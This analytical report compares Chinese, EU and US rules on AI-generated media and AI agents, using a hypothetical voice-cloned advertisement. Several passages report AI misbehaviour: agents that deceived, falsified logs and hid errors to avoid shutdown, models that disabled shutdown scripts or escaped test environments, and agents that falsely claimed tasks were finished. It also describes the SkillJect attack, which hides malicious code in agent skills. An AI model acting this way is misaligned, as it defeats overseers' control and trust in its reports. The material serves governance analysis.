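A federal law can override state laws on the same subject. Technology companies have pressed for such a law because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state's statute by itself, so California's marking duties remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

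Governor Gavin Newsom signed more AI bills on 30 September, as announced in the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). In *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), WilmerHale writes that the last days of that month illustrate "the growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance".

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would divide responsibility along the supply chain. The AI LEAD Act would treat an AI system as a product. The developer would be liable for harm from a defective design or a failure to warn. A deployer would become liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. In the plaster example, the first question would be whether the dubbing app's operator had changed the speech model or only connected to it.

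The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. Publishers of unauthorised replicas would be liable, as would firms whose products are primarily designed to make them, and platforms would have to remove replicas after a notice. The Act would count as intellectual property law under Section 230, which would end the disagreement between the appeals courts. The maker of the general speech model would probably not be liable, since the model has many lawful uses, but the maker of an app that advertises celebrity voices would be. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

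### The five duties compared with China

| Duty | United States | Main difference from China |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marking | In California, whoever produces the system; large platforms must preserve and show marks from January 2027 | One state's duty, and none for text |
| Visible labelling | No general duty; some states require notices in particular advertisements | No label by default |
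| Identity checks | No general duty | No check before users publish |
| Consent of the person shown | Publishers of intimate images risk prosecution; advertisers risk a claim under state law | No general duty to prompt users about consent |
| Review and removal | Platforms remove intimate images after a request | No general duty to screen in advance |

The United States differs most sharply from China on identity checks. California's 2026 bill forbids a covered provider from making access to its system depend on personal information beyond what the Act strictly requires. A phone number is personal information, so a dubbing app that copied the Chinese sign-up process might break Californian law. Read literally, the rule would also stop a face-swap app from requiring a live selfie before it swaps a face, although that check would have protected the colleague in the nightclub clip. A court might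 read the rule more narrowly, as a ban on using marking as a pretext to collect data, but the bill has no exception for preventing impersonation.

The systems also differ in when anyone has to act. A Chinese provider must look for illegal content before a victim knows that it exists. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform's 48 hours to remove a picture begin when the person shown sends a valid request, and someone whose picture circulates only in a private group may never learn of it. American law requires platforms to inspect less of what people write and share, but it gives victims a stronger claim to removal once they have found the image. The 48-hour rule does not cover the actress, because her advertisement shows nothing intimate. She would have to persuade the platform to apply its own policies, or find the seller and sue.

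## What do China's 2026 documents on AI agents require, and of whom?

An AI agent that clones a voice or posts a video in China is subject to the rules on deep synthesis, generative AI and labelling, as any other service would be. In 2026 the authorities published four documents that deal with agents more directly: a policy document in May, measures on human-like AI that took effect in July, a safety framework in September and a research report on standards. Only the measures on human-like AI bind companies, and they don't cover most agents that do practical work.

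### What counts as an agent

The CAC, the economic planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* (the "agent opinions") on 8 May 2026. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the opinions define agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks autonomously, and call them an important form of AI products and services. An agent is therefore something a company supplies, with no legal standing of its own, which fits the Hangzhou court's view that a chatbot cannot make a binding promise.

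The definition is broad and sets no minimum level of autonomy, so a chatbot that remembers its user and can search the web might qualify. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gives phone assistants, "stewards" on other devices and cloud-based agents as examples. The 19 uses that the agent opinions promote also include hotel-cleaning robots and software that helps officials approve permits. The breadth matters little while the definition triggers no duties, but it will matter if agents ever need their own filing.

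Chinese apps also use the word "agent" (智能体) for chatbot characters that users create by choosing a name, a personality and a way of speaking, and many of these characters only hold conversations. The agent opinions are mostly about software that acts on people's behalf. Software that keeps people company is the subject of the human-like measures.

### Three kinds of decision

Item 6 of the agent opinions divides decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those that the agent may make by itself. The user must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The agent must not go beyond what the user authorised.

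Suppose the plaster seller gives all of the advertising to an agent. The agent could reasonably choose the music by itself, but should probably ask the seller before paying to promote the video. Only the seller should be able to confirm that the actress has agreed to the use of her voice. If the agent ticks that box itself, the consent prompt under the deep synthesis provisions serves no purpose.

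Those are guesses, because the agent opinions don't list any decisions under the three headings or specify who should sort them. The seller, the agent's developer and the dubbing app might each sort them differently. Geopolitechs expects this uncertainty to turn ordinary product features, such as placing orders, making payments, deleting files and emailing customers, into regulatory questions.

Item 6 protects users from their own agents, so it gives the actress, who is not a user, no right to know what the agent did with her voice. Item 10 calls for tighter security management to keep people from using agents for fraud, false information and privacy violations, but it doesn't assign the work to anyone.

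Agents may also be hard to keep within their authority. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI, describes an experiment in which researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave agents tasks that could only be completed through malicious action. Eight of the ten leading models tested had misalignment rates above 65%. Models with stronger reasoning did no better, but they tended to break the rules openly and justify doing so, while others used deception. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke misconduct, so the rates don't show how often an advertising agent would overstep its authority in ordinary use.

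### Sensitive sectors and everything else

Under item 11 of the agent opinions, regulators should treat agents differently according to where people use them and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's regulator decide which uses to permit, and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on self-assessment, information reporting, governance by platforms and industry self-regulation.

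The agent opinions don't list the sensitive sectors. The best hint is probably Item 3, which supports mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. An agent that drafts internal memos clearly does office work. An agent that produces news clips is closer to the media sector, and one that makes advertisements could count as either office work or media.

Item 11 also ties filing, testing and recalls to existing laws, regulations and standards, so it doesn't create a new licence. An agent that calls a filed model and serves the public may already need registration under the CAC's generative AI procedures. Separate filing for agents is still a plan. Zhao Jingwu reports in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, a column in *Legal Daily* on 4 December 2026, that the new national informatisation plan for 2026–2030 calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models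 and human-like services.

The agent opinions don't specify who would carry out a recall. An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and be offered in a third company's store. The model maker could withdraw the model, the service provider could switch off the agent, or the store could stop offering it.

### The parties named

The agent opinions name four kinds of supplier without defining them: developers, development platforms, distribution platforms and service providers. Presumably, a development platform is a site where customers build agents from ready-made parts, and a distribution platform is a store where other people find them.

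| Party | Role in the agent opinions | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors; apply filing, testing and recalls | Instruction to officials, within existing law |
| Development platforms, distribution platforms and service providers | Write fair platform rules, user agreements and privacy policies that define the rights and responsibilities of suppliers and customers | Authorities "guide" them |
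| Developers, both kinds of platform and service providers | Take part in credit evaluation | Voluntary |
| Industry associations and large companies | Write joint rules on compliance, algorithms, intellectual property and competition | Authorities encourage them |
| Users | Keep the right to know and the final decision | A principle for product design |

The companies therefore divide most rights and duties among themselves by contract. The platform usually writes the contract, and a small customer who dislikes the terms can only go elsewhere. The agreements are supposed to be "fair and reasonable", but the agent opinions contain no test of fairness. The actress also cannot enforce an agreement between the seller and a platform.

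Credit evaluation might cover some misconduct that contracts don't, since it targets practices such as false advertising and concealing defects. But the agent opinions encourage only suppliers to take part in it, which leaves out the plaster seller, who is a customer.

The list of parties does not include model makers. Item 9 calls for stronger security around access to models, API calls and extension tools, but again does not say who should provide it. AI Safety in China describes an attack on such tools, called SkillJect, in which researchers hid malicious code inside "skills", the add-on packages that some coding agents use. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for simply inserting malicious instructions. If a poisoned package made an agent publish a fake endorsement, the package's author, the store and the company that installed it could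 each blame the others, and the agent opinions would not help a court decide which of them was responsible.

Legal scholars at Nanjing University released a draft "AI Basic Law" on 9 April 2026 that would separate the duties of developers, providers, deployers and users more firmly. None of the CAC's binding rules on synthetic media defines a deployer role.

Zhao Jingwu points out that the technology, business models and division of labour in the agent industry have not yet settled. That is a good reason for the authorities to avoid fixed roles for now, but people harmed in the meantime have to rely on roles written for chatbots and face-swap apps.

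### Registration, identities and records

Item 4 proposes to "explore" platforms on which agents would register. Each agent would declare what it can do and have a digital identity that other systems could check. People could look up its developer, how it is deployed, the protocols it uses and its compliance certificates. The agencies also want research on how agents could make lawful payments and resolve conflicts with one another.

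A registered identity would help with the plaster video, because the video's metadata can't show that an agent posted it. If the video platform recorded the uploading agent's identity, an investigator could look up its developer. But the information listed in item 4 doesn't include the customer the agent works for or the model it runs on, so finding the seller would still depend on the service provider's logs.

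Item 7 proposes keeping verifiable, traceable records of what agents do in key settings, perhaps with blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record in which each entry contains a check code computed from the previous one, so later tampering can be detected. For the advertisement, the record might show that the seller approved a budget at 10:02, the agent ordered the cloned voice at 10:05 and the clip went online at 10:20. A judge could then see whether the agent had followed its instructions. This bears on how far the seller could foresee and control the harm, which the Supreme People's Court tells judges to consider.

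A blockchain protects an entry from later changes, but the entry may already be false when it is written. In the experiment with malicious tasks, agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. A trustworthy record would have to come from systems outside the agent's control, such as the payment service and the video platform. The agent opinions don't specify who would keep these records, for how long, or whether someone like the actress could see them.

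### What took effect on 15 July 2026

Some commentary treats the agent opinions as law. Nair's *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* describes them and the human-like measures as two binding regulations that China activated on 15 July 2026.

Only the human-like measures took effect that day, under their Article 32. The agent opinions have no date of entry into force and no penalties. On the State Council's website, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes them as implementation guidelines. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* lists them only as adopted on 8 May, but for the human-like measures it also gives a date of entry into force.

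The mistake may come from articles that discuss the documents together. For instance, Sarah Zhao's *China's new AI rules* presents new rules on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI as three developments of July 2026.

A regulator therefore can't fine a company for ignoring the three kinds of decision in item 6. It could still act if the company's agent leaked personal information or produced illegal content, but only under the statutes and measures that already cover those acts. The agencies have said they will improve supporting policies, so parts of the agent opinions may later appear in binding rules.

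### Who provides a human-like service?

The human-like measures cover services that imitate a personality and offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. The measures, issued by the CAC and four other bodies, don't define "provider", so the provider is whoever offers such a service, including a company running a companion app. Lawyers disagree about whether foreign companies are covered. Han Kun, commenting on the December 2025 draft, thought its wording could cover services offered from abroad, and noted that providers didn't have to be legal persons. Latham & Watkins consider it unlikely that the final text covers offshore providers, because it doesn't mention them and the generative AI measures do. Latham's reading of the final text seems better supported, but relying on it would be risky for a foreign company with many Chinese users.

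The measures are inconsistent about companion apps built on another company's model. Article 11, on training data, applies only where the provider itself trains or fine-tunes a model. This avoids a problem Pi found in the generative AI measures, which can be read as making small firms responsible for training data they never saw. But Article 23 requires every safety assessment to cover the processing of training data, with no exception for providers that processed none. The app company would have to get that information from the model's supplier, which has no duty under the measures to provide it.

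Article 16 also bars a provider from giving users' interaction data to third parties unless a law provides for it or the user clearly agrees. An app that calls a model through an API sends each message to the model maker. The app company could ask every user to agree, or argue that the model maker only processes the messages on the company's behalf. The measures don't specify whether the rule covers such processing.

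Many of the other rules concern users' welfare. Providers must not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and need a parent's consent before offering other human-like services to children under 14. They must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and tell them clearly that they are talking to AI. If a user seems about to commit suicide or is suffering a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft required a human to take over such conversations, which would have been hard at scale.

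### Safety assessments and app stores

Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office in any of these cases:

- It launches a human-like service or adds such a function to an existing one.
- New technology causes a major change in the service.
- The service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- The service carries risks that may affect national security or the public interest.

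The CAC can add other cases, and authorities at provincial level or above can order an assessment at any time. Even a companion app with 300 users needs an assessment for its launch, and another when it reaches either user threshold. Provincial offices review the reports on paper every year and can inspect a provider on site if they think it necessary.

App stores must check whether an app that offers human-like services has completed its assessment and filing. If the app has broken the rules, the store must refuse to list it, post a warning, suspend it or remove it. But the penalty clause, Article 30, covers only providers, so a regulator would need another law to fine a store that neglects these duties. The deep synthesis provisions have the same gap.

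### Why Doubao and Qwen withdrew their agents

On 3 July 2026, ByteDance told users of its chatbot Doubao that the agent feature would close on 15 July. The next day Alibaba announced that its Qwen app would disable "humanlike interactive agents and user-created agent functions" on 10 July and its broader agent functions on 15 July. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that both apps had offered agents made by the companies and by users, including assistants, tutors, role-playing characters and companions.

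Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason. The timing and Qwen's wording, which closely matches the name of the regulated service, suggest that the measures caused the withdrawals. This evidence is circumstantial, but the measures gave both companies strong reasons to act.

A user can turn a study helper into a virtual girlfriend by rewriting a few lines of instructions. The company would then have to keep that service from minors and watch for dependence and crises among users of characters it did not write. It can't easily tell in advance which characters are exempt, because the exclusion for tutors and work assistants depends on whether continuing emotional interaction develops. Closing the feature was simpler than checking every character, which would be expensive, but closing it also removed many tutors and assistants that the measures would not have covered.

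The Beijing Internet Court gave companies another reason for caution when it held the bookkeeping app's operator liable as a content provider for a virtual double of a celebrity that users had created.

Doubao gave users twelve days' notice of the closure and said their data would stay in the app until 15 October. Some Qwen users had six days' notice, and lost access to their agents' settings and earlier conversations once the functions closed. Article 20 of the measures requires advance notice when a service closes, but sets no minimum period and wasn't yet in force when the companies made their announcements.

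### The safety framework and the standards report

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, released the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance. The framework isn't mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the law scholar Wen Yuheng in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

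TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for clear safety responsibilities for developers of models and algorithms, service providers, and users. It has separate safety guidelines for developing models, building and deploying applications, operating applications, and using them. The guidelines therefore distinguish the company that builds an application from the company that runs it, a distinction the CAC's binding rules don't make. Companies carry the main responsibility and should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The government's role is to write rules, improve standards and monitor.

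The framework groups the risks of agents under four headings:

- Identity and permissions: someone steals an agent's credentials or imitates it, or a company gives it more access than it needs.
- Planning: the agent misunderstands its task or an attacker redirects it.
- Tools: an attacker takes over or poisons a tool that the agent calls.
- Memory: the agent keeps things it shouldn't, remembers them wrongly or leaks them.

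Different companies control these risks. The company that connects an agent to accounts can limit the agent's permissions, but it can do little about a model's poor planning except choose another model. According to the framework, the maker of an open model can't repair every copy after release, while outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of a closed one. Those differences would support separate duties for makers of open and closed models, which the Supreme People's Court has already asked judges to consider.

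Some of the harm may come from actions nobody requested. The framework cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, and of models that escaped a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores. Fault is hard to assign here because the user gave a lawful instruction and the provider may not have foreseen the result. For robots that work closely with people, the framework lists unclear responsibility as a risk in itself, since it can leave no basis for holding anyone accountable after an accident.

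TC260 had published a 90-page report on agent safety earlier in the year. According to AI Safety in China, the report identifies 11 threats across four abilities of an agent (perception, planning, memory and action) and matches them with countermeasures, including limits on what agents may do and ways for people to intervene. Sorting threats by ability doesn't establish which company must apply each countermeasure.

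The report also proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one to two years. A general security framework for agents comes first. Others cover security testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and the classification of applications by security level. The cooperation standard could have the most effect on who is responsible, because it would have to cover results produced jointly by agents from different suppliers. If the CAC introduces filing for agents, the new standards could become as hard to avoid as TC260's generative AI standard is in model filing, and companies would learn their duties from the test documents before any statute defined their roles.

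## Where do companies that run many agents fall between the roles?

Some companies already run agents for clients, using models they did not make. These agent intermediaries may host, configure or deploy the agents. Chinese, European and Californian rules have no separate role for them, so their duties depend on which existing role they fit.

### Three kinds of intermediary

Agent-building platforms such as ByteDance's Coze let customers choose a model, write instructions, connect tools and launch an agent without programming. Doubao and Qwen offered a simpler version inside their chat apps until they withdrew it in July. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an internet observer who thought the companies wanted to stop third parties from abusing the agents and to spend less on a business with little commercial promise.

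In China, marketing agencies called multi-channel networks (MCNs) sign up online creators, manage their accounts and sell advertising on them. AI lets these agencies publish far more with far fewer people. In 2024 police found that one person in Jiangxi province controlled five MCNs, with 842 accounts, and had used AI software to write thousands of false articles a day.

Other firms have agents that give work to other agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. In a later version, a second agent acted as chief executive. Results improved at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Anthropic supplied both agents, so it was easy to see whose they were. This would be harder if one company's agent had ordered the work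 from another company's agent.

Becoming an intermediary is now cheap. Toh's *AI Agent regulation* reports that in early 2026 people queued outside Tencent's Shenzhen office for help installing OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, and that local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi subsidised projects based on it.

### One clip and the companies behind it

Suppose an agency with ten employees runs 300 agents for 40 clients, one of which is the plaster seller. Firm A's model writes scripts, makes pictures and clones voices. Firm B's agent platform calls that model through an API, hosts the agents and connects them to other tools. Each agent posts four clips a day, for a total of 1,200.

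One agent, told to sell more plasters, finds an interview with the actress, has the model clone her voice and posts a clip on a video platform. The clip has no visible label because an agency employee, when opening the account, asked B for unlabelled files and accepted B's terms. A compression tool the agent used has also removed the metadata. The agent doesn't declare that AI made the clip.

The table shows who has each of the five duties. "Clear" means the rules identify someone, "disputed" means the rules can reasonably be read in more than one way, and "empty" means nobody has the duty.

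| Duty | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marking | Disputed: A and B can both be service providers, but the file has room for one producer's name | Disputed: B, or the agency if it offers the agents under its own name | Disputed: A or B, depending on who "produces" the system |
| Visible labelling | Clear: the agency, because it asked B for unlabelled files | Clear: the agency, if it decides how the agents work | Empty |
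| Identity checks | Clear for account holders: B and the video platform. Empty for the agent and the client | Empty | Empty |
| Consent of the person shown | Disputed: B must prompt the agency, but only software may see the prompt | Disputed: the client or the agency, under data protection and national law | Empty, although the actress can sue |
| Review and removal | Clear: B screens inputs and outputs, and the video platform manages what users post | Clear: the video platform, after a report | Empty: the clip shows nothing intimate |

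### Is the agency only a user?

An agency that sells finished clips counts as a user under the deep synthesis provisions, the same role as someone who swaps a friend's face into a clip as a joke. It doesn't have to screen what its agents make, keep logs or handle complaints, and the penalty article does not cover users.

The agency becomes a service provider if it sells access to the agents themselves, for example through an agency-branded website where each client logs in and types instructions for its own agents. This is true even though B hosts the agents and A supplies the model. The law firm Reed Smith expects regulators to treat agent products offered to customers, vendors or other outside parties as services to the public. If they do, the agency would need both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing, which in practice only companies with a presence in China can obtain.

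That reading is cautious, since 40 business clients are a small "public". But two agencies could publish identical clips and have very different duties because one takes its clients' instructions through a website and the other by telephone, so an agency can reduce its duties by choosing the telephone.

For the plaster clip, China's Advertising Law fills much of this gap. It covers firms that design, produce or arrange advertisements for others. Article 33 requires the advertiser or such a firm to get written consent before using someone's name or image in an advertisement, and Article 34 requires the firm to check the advertisement's content. A voice that introduces itself as the actress uses her name, so the agency can't avoid these duties by claiming to be only a user of AI.

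The gap is wider for content that isn't advertising. If the agents post invented stories about the actress to attract followers, the Advertising Law doesn't apply until someone starts selling something. Until then, the agency has a user's labelling duty and can be sued, but it has no duty to review 1,200 clips a day before they go online.

### Identity checks stop at the account

B checks the agency's company code once, and 300 agents then work under the agency's account. The video platform checks a phone number for each account that posts, but doesn't have to find out whether a person or a program is using the account.

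The platform can identify the plaster seller if the agent posts from the seller's own account. If the agent uses an account registered to an agency employee, the platform's records identify only the employee, so the platform won't know who the seller is unless the agency reveals its client.

China already has some rules for groups of accounts. The CAC's July 2023 notice on "self-media" (independent accounts that publish to the public) covers multi-channel networks (MCNs), which are agencies that represent such accounts. It requires platforms to manage an MCN and its contracted accounts together. Platforms must show the agency's name on each account's page, and can restrict or remove an agency whose accounts repeatedly break the rules. This is the closest existing model for a duty on companies that run many agents, because it covers an agency's accounts as a group.

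The notice is written for agencies that have signed contracts with creators. It is unclear whether it covers an agency whose "creators" are all its own software. A platform also can't group the accounts unless it knows that they belong to the same agency. The CAC's general content rules, in force since 2020, forbid fake registrations, illegal trade in accounts and manual or technical manipulation of accounts, but they don't limit how many accounts a firm can properly register and run.

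Giving every agent an identity would help only if the record led to a person or company, since an agent can't pay a fine or answer a summons. Reed Smith describes draft guidance from the standards committee TC260 on deploying "OpenClaw-like agents", which advises companies to keep a register of approved agents that records how each is deployed, who is responsible for it and what it can access. The guidance is about agents that employees install without permission, but if the agency kept such a register and added a column for the client, it could quickly answer an investigator's main question.

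Attackers can also fake identities. Nannini and colleagues cite research on deployed agents in which attackers impersonated others, and point out that the people affected then can't tell which system they are dealing with. A platform should therefore check an agent's identity with the company that issued it instead of relying on the name the agent gives.

### Who told the agent to do it?

Even if the metadata had survived, it would have identified only A or B. An investigator would then have needed B's log to trace the clip to the agency, and the agency would have had to reveal which client the clip was made for and which instructions produced it.

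The last step is the weakest. B must keep its log for at least six months because it handed over an unlabelled file, but the labelling measures don't require the agency to record anything. A judge can draw conclusions against a company that refuses to produce its records, though that does not help much if the agency never kept any.

Each additional company makes the trail harder to complete. Suppose B's platform can't clone voices, so the agent orders the voice from the dubbing app's agent, which buys it from another supplier. An investigator now needs matching records from four companies. If each has a 90% chance of still holding the right record, independently of the others, the investigator will complete the trail only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

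The records may also be wrong. Nannini and colleagues report that some deployed agents said they had finished a task when the underlying system showed they had not. A log written by the agency's own agents is therefore weaker evidence than B's record of their tool calls or the video platform's record of their uploads.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop at which 30 experts discussed the risks of agents, warns that the records needed for accountability can become a form of surveillance. It suggests layered audit trails that give different people access to different details. For the plaster clip, the file could carry a client code that means nothing to viewers, and the agency would keep the matching name and disclose it to an investigator or a court. This would work better than printing every client's name in a public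 file, though it again depends on a duty to keep the record that links codes to names.

### A consent prompt that only software reads

The consent prompt can at least make a person using B's service hesitate, but an agent may dismiss it in a fraction of a second or receive it as text in an API response that no employee opens.

The agency might argue that it never agreed to anything, citing the Hangzhou chatbot ruling. Gowling WLG summarises that ruling as holding that an AI can't act as anyone's agent or representative. But the Hangzhou company had not set up its chatbot to make offers, whereas the agency set up its agents to use B's service and deal with whatever appeared on the screen. Under Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law, a contract concluded through an automated system also binds the party that uses the system.

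The agency therefore still has to obtain consent, even if nobody read the reminder. B's duty is less clear. The provisions don't specify whether a prompt shown only to software counts as prompting the user, so B might formally comply by showing a message that it knows nobody will read.

B could solve this by reserving the consent step for a named person at the agency and blocking the voice tool until that person has uploaded the actress's written agreement. If 5% of the 1,200 daily clips use a real person's voice and each check takes two minutes, the checks would take two hours a day. Checking every clip would take 40 hours, half of the ten employees' working time.

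Checking everything might also be less effective. Nannini and colleagues cite a warning in a legal analysis that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. An employee who approves 1,200 clips a day would be in that position, but one who looks at 60 requests to copy a voice could stop some of them.

### In-house agents with a public audience

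An agency that uses AI agents only in its own work seems to be exempt from China's generative AI measures, even if its clips reach millions of people.

When B is in the chain, the public loses fairly little protection through the exemption. B provides a deep synthesis service to the agency, and the deep synthesis provisions apply whether or not that service is open to the public. B must therefore screen the content, keep logs and add marks. Under Reed Smith's reading, B also offers a generative AI service to the public, since the agency is an outside customer.

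The position is much worse if the agency drops A and B, downloads an open-weight model and runs OpenClaw on its own servers. Nobody then provides it with a service, and it is hardly a service provider itself because it sells finished clips, so nobody has to write the metadata, screen the script or prompt anyone about the actress's consent. The agency must still declare AI content when it posts, and the video platform must add a notice if it suspects AI. Whether the clip gets labelled therefore depends on the agency's honesty and the platform's detector.

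EU law handles this case better because the agency would have two overlapping roles instead of none. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the AI Act's separation of provider and deployer "collapses" when a deployer builds an agent around an open-weight model and connects it to a live database. They are right that this company has created something the model maker never saw. But the Act also treats a company as a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. The agency would therefore be both provider and deployer, and would have to add both the hidden mark and the visible disclosure.

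Osmond and Jego's objection is stronger when several companies each contribute part of an agent's behaviour. The Act's roles don't determine how a court should divide liability among A, B and the agency if a weakness in the model, a badly designed tool and a careless instruction together produced the clip.

Under California's marking law, the self-hosting agency has no duty because outsiders can't use its system. The state's upcoming duty on download sites may help with new models, but the agency can keep using a copy it already has.

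### Fifty agents and one threshold

Some duties start only when a service has enough users, so a company might try to avoid them by splitting its users among many agents. China's measures on human-like AI require a safety assessment at 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. If a company ran 50 companion characters with 20,000 monthly users each, every character would be well below 100,000, but the total could be up to 1 million.

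The number of different people depends on how many characters each of them uses:

| Average number of characters per user | Different monthly users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 20,000 |

If the company has to count all 50 agents together, it reaches the threshold unless the average user talks to more than ten of them a month, which is unlikely for companions.

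Article 22 requires the provider to do the assessment but counts users per service, and the measures do not define a single service. If the 50 characters share an app, a login and a user agreement, the natural reading is that they are one service and the company has passed the threshold. If each has its own name, app and account system, the company can argue that it runs 50 services. Counting users per provider would remove that argument, unless the company put each character in a separate subsidiary.

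Splitting the service would not save the company much, however, because every launch needs its own assessment. One app with 50 characters would need an assessment at launch and another when it passed the threshold, while 50 separate apps would need 50 at launch. The main advantage of splitting is that officials would see many small services and might not notice that one company has a million users. Provincial offices could catch this by sorting the reports by provider.

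The thresholds don't matter for most of the marketing agency's 300 agents, which post clips and don't form relationships with viewers. They could matter for any that play virtual influencers and chat privately with fans every day.

California had a clearer version of this gap until it dropped its million-user threshold in September. Before that, a company with 50 generators of 20,000 users each would have been exempt from the marking duty. The EU's labelling duties have never depended on user numbers.

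### What the companies don't know about one another

Each company knows something about the plaster clip that the others don't. Firm A knows how easily its model copies a famous voice. Firm B knows which tools the agent called, including the one that dropped the metadata. The agency knows the client and the instructions.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act relies too heavily on model providers' documents to pass such knowledge along the chain. A model maker can't foresee every risk that arises when another company gives the model particular tools, permissions and surroundings. The people running an agent therefore have to keep managing risks after launch. They need technical means to watch and override the agent as well as documents.

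They call the result a "many-hands problem", in which no participant sees or is responsible for the whole. Companies that supply tools for agents are the hardest to place, since they often provide neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system. For example, the maker of the compression tool has no duty under Article 50, even though its tool removed the mark, possibly without the maker knowing that the file had one. For high-risk systems, the Act requires written agreements between providers and the suppliers of tools and components. An advertising agent is not normally high-risk, so B can't rely on that rule to make the toolmaker preserve the mark.

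Nannini and colleagues classify agents by what they do. In their classification, sales and marketing agents trigger the Act's transparency rules and data protection law, and also the Digital Services Act when they publish on platforms. They advise providers to list every external action an agent takes, its data flows, the systems connected to it and the people it affects. Such a list would have included the actress, who does not appear in the documents that A and B exchange with their customers.

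B will find their advice harder to follow because it can't predict what its customers will build. It can forbid certain uses by contract and technical limits, or design the platform to meet the strictest requirements it can foresee. If it does neither, a customer's high-risk use may later bring duties for B as well. A platform that sells marketing agents can easily forbid job screening, but unauthorised voice cloning is harder to forbid because B can't tell from a voice sample whether the speaker consented.

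Nannini and colleagues also argue that transparency duties extend beyond an agent's user to everyone whose rights or interests it affects, including the audience when it posts on a social platform. In some cases this goes further than the text of Article 50, whose first paragraph protects people who interact directly with a system, such as a viewer who gets a reply from the agent in the comments. Someone who only watches has a right to be told about a deepfake, but not about an ordinary cartoon advertisement that an agent drew and posted.

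Companies also publish little about their agents. Nannini and colleagues cite an index of 30 agent products, in which fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported outside safety evaluations. An agency choosing between platforms would often have only the supplier's sales material. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that companies already collect under the Act at the EU's AI Office or another central body. This would help regulators see patterns across suppliers, but would not by itself show the agency why a mark disappeared.

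### Do existing rules already reach the agency?

Most of these gaps are arguably problems of applying existing duties and need no new role. Jenkins and colleagues write that accountability is difficult for agents even though regulation exists, because the existing duties belong to roles and sectors that don't match a whole agent workflow. On this view, the task is to make current duties work along the supply chain. A company can have several roles at once, and it takes on a provider's duties as soon as it does a provider's work.

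Private law is even more flexible, because judges following the Supreme People's Court's Opinions look at who could foresee and control the harm. They can hold the agency liable however the CAC classifies it, since the agency chose the tools, wrote the instructions and let the agents post without review. In June 2026, MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* reported a ruling against a provider whose AI had generated false information that damaged someone's reputation. The court did not impose strict liability, so fault rules can apply to AI companies without making them liable for everything their systems produce.

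According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts believe that people can still restrain agents through computing quotas, spending limits, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. B and the agency hold most of those controls, so it is fair to ask why they didn't use them.

Whether the agency is a user or a provider matters in court as well as to regulators. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, according to an official commentary on the Opinions, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. If the agency is a user, it could therefore argue that A and B should carry more of the blame because the agent chose the actress's voice by itself, but if it is a provider to its clients, the same principle counts against it.

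Reed Smith is less confident that existing law is adequate. It thinks the rules on agency, joint liability and product liability leave it unclear who is liable when an agent makes a mistake, because responsibility is spread among developers, model providers, deploying companies and employees. It advises companies to allocate liability in contracts, for instance with indemnity clauses, under which one party agrees to cover another's losses. The firm seems too pessimistic about faked endorsements, since Chinese courts have already divided liability along a chain of companies that sold a cloned voice. Its view is more convincing for an action that nobody asked for, such as an agent hiring another agent to attack a competitor's account.

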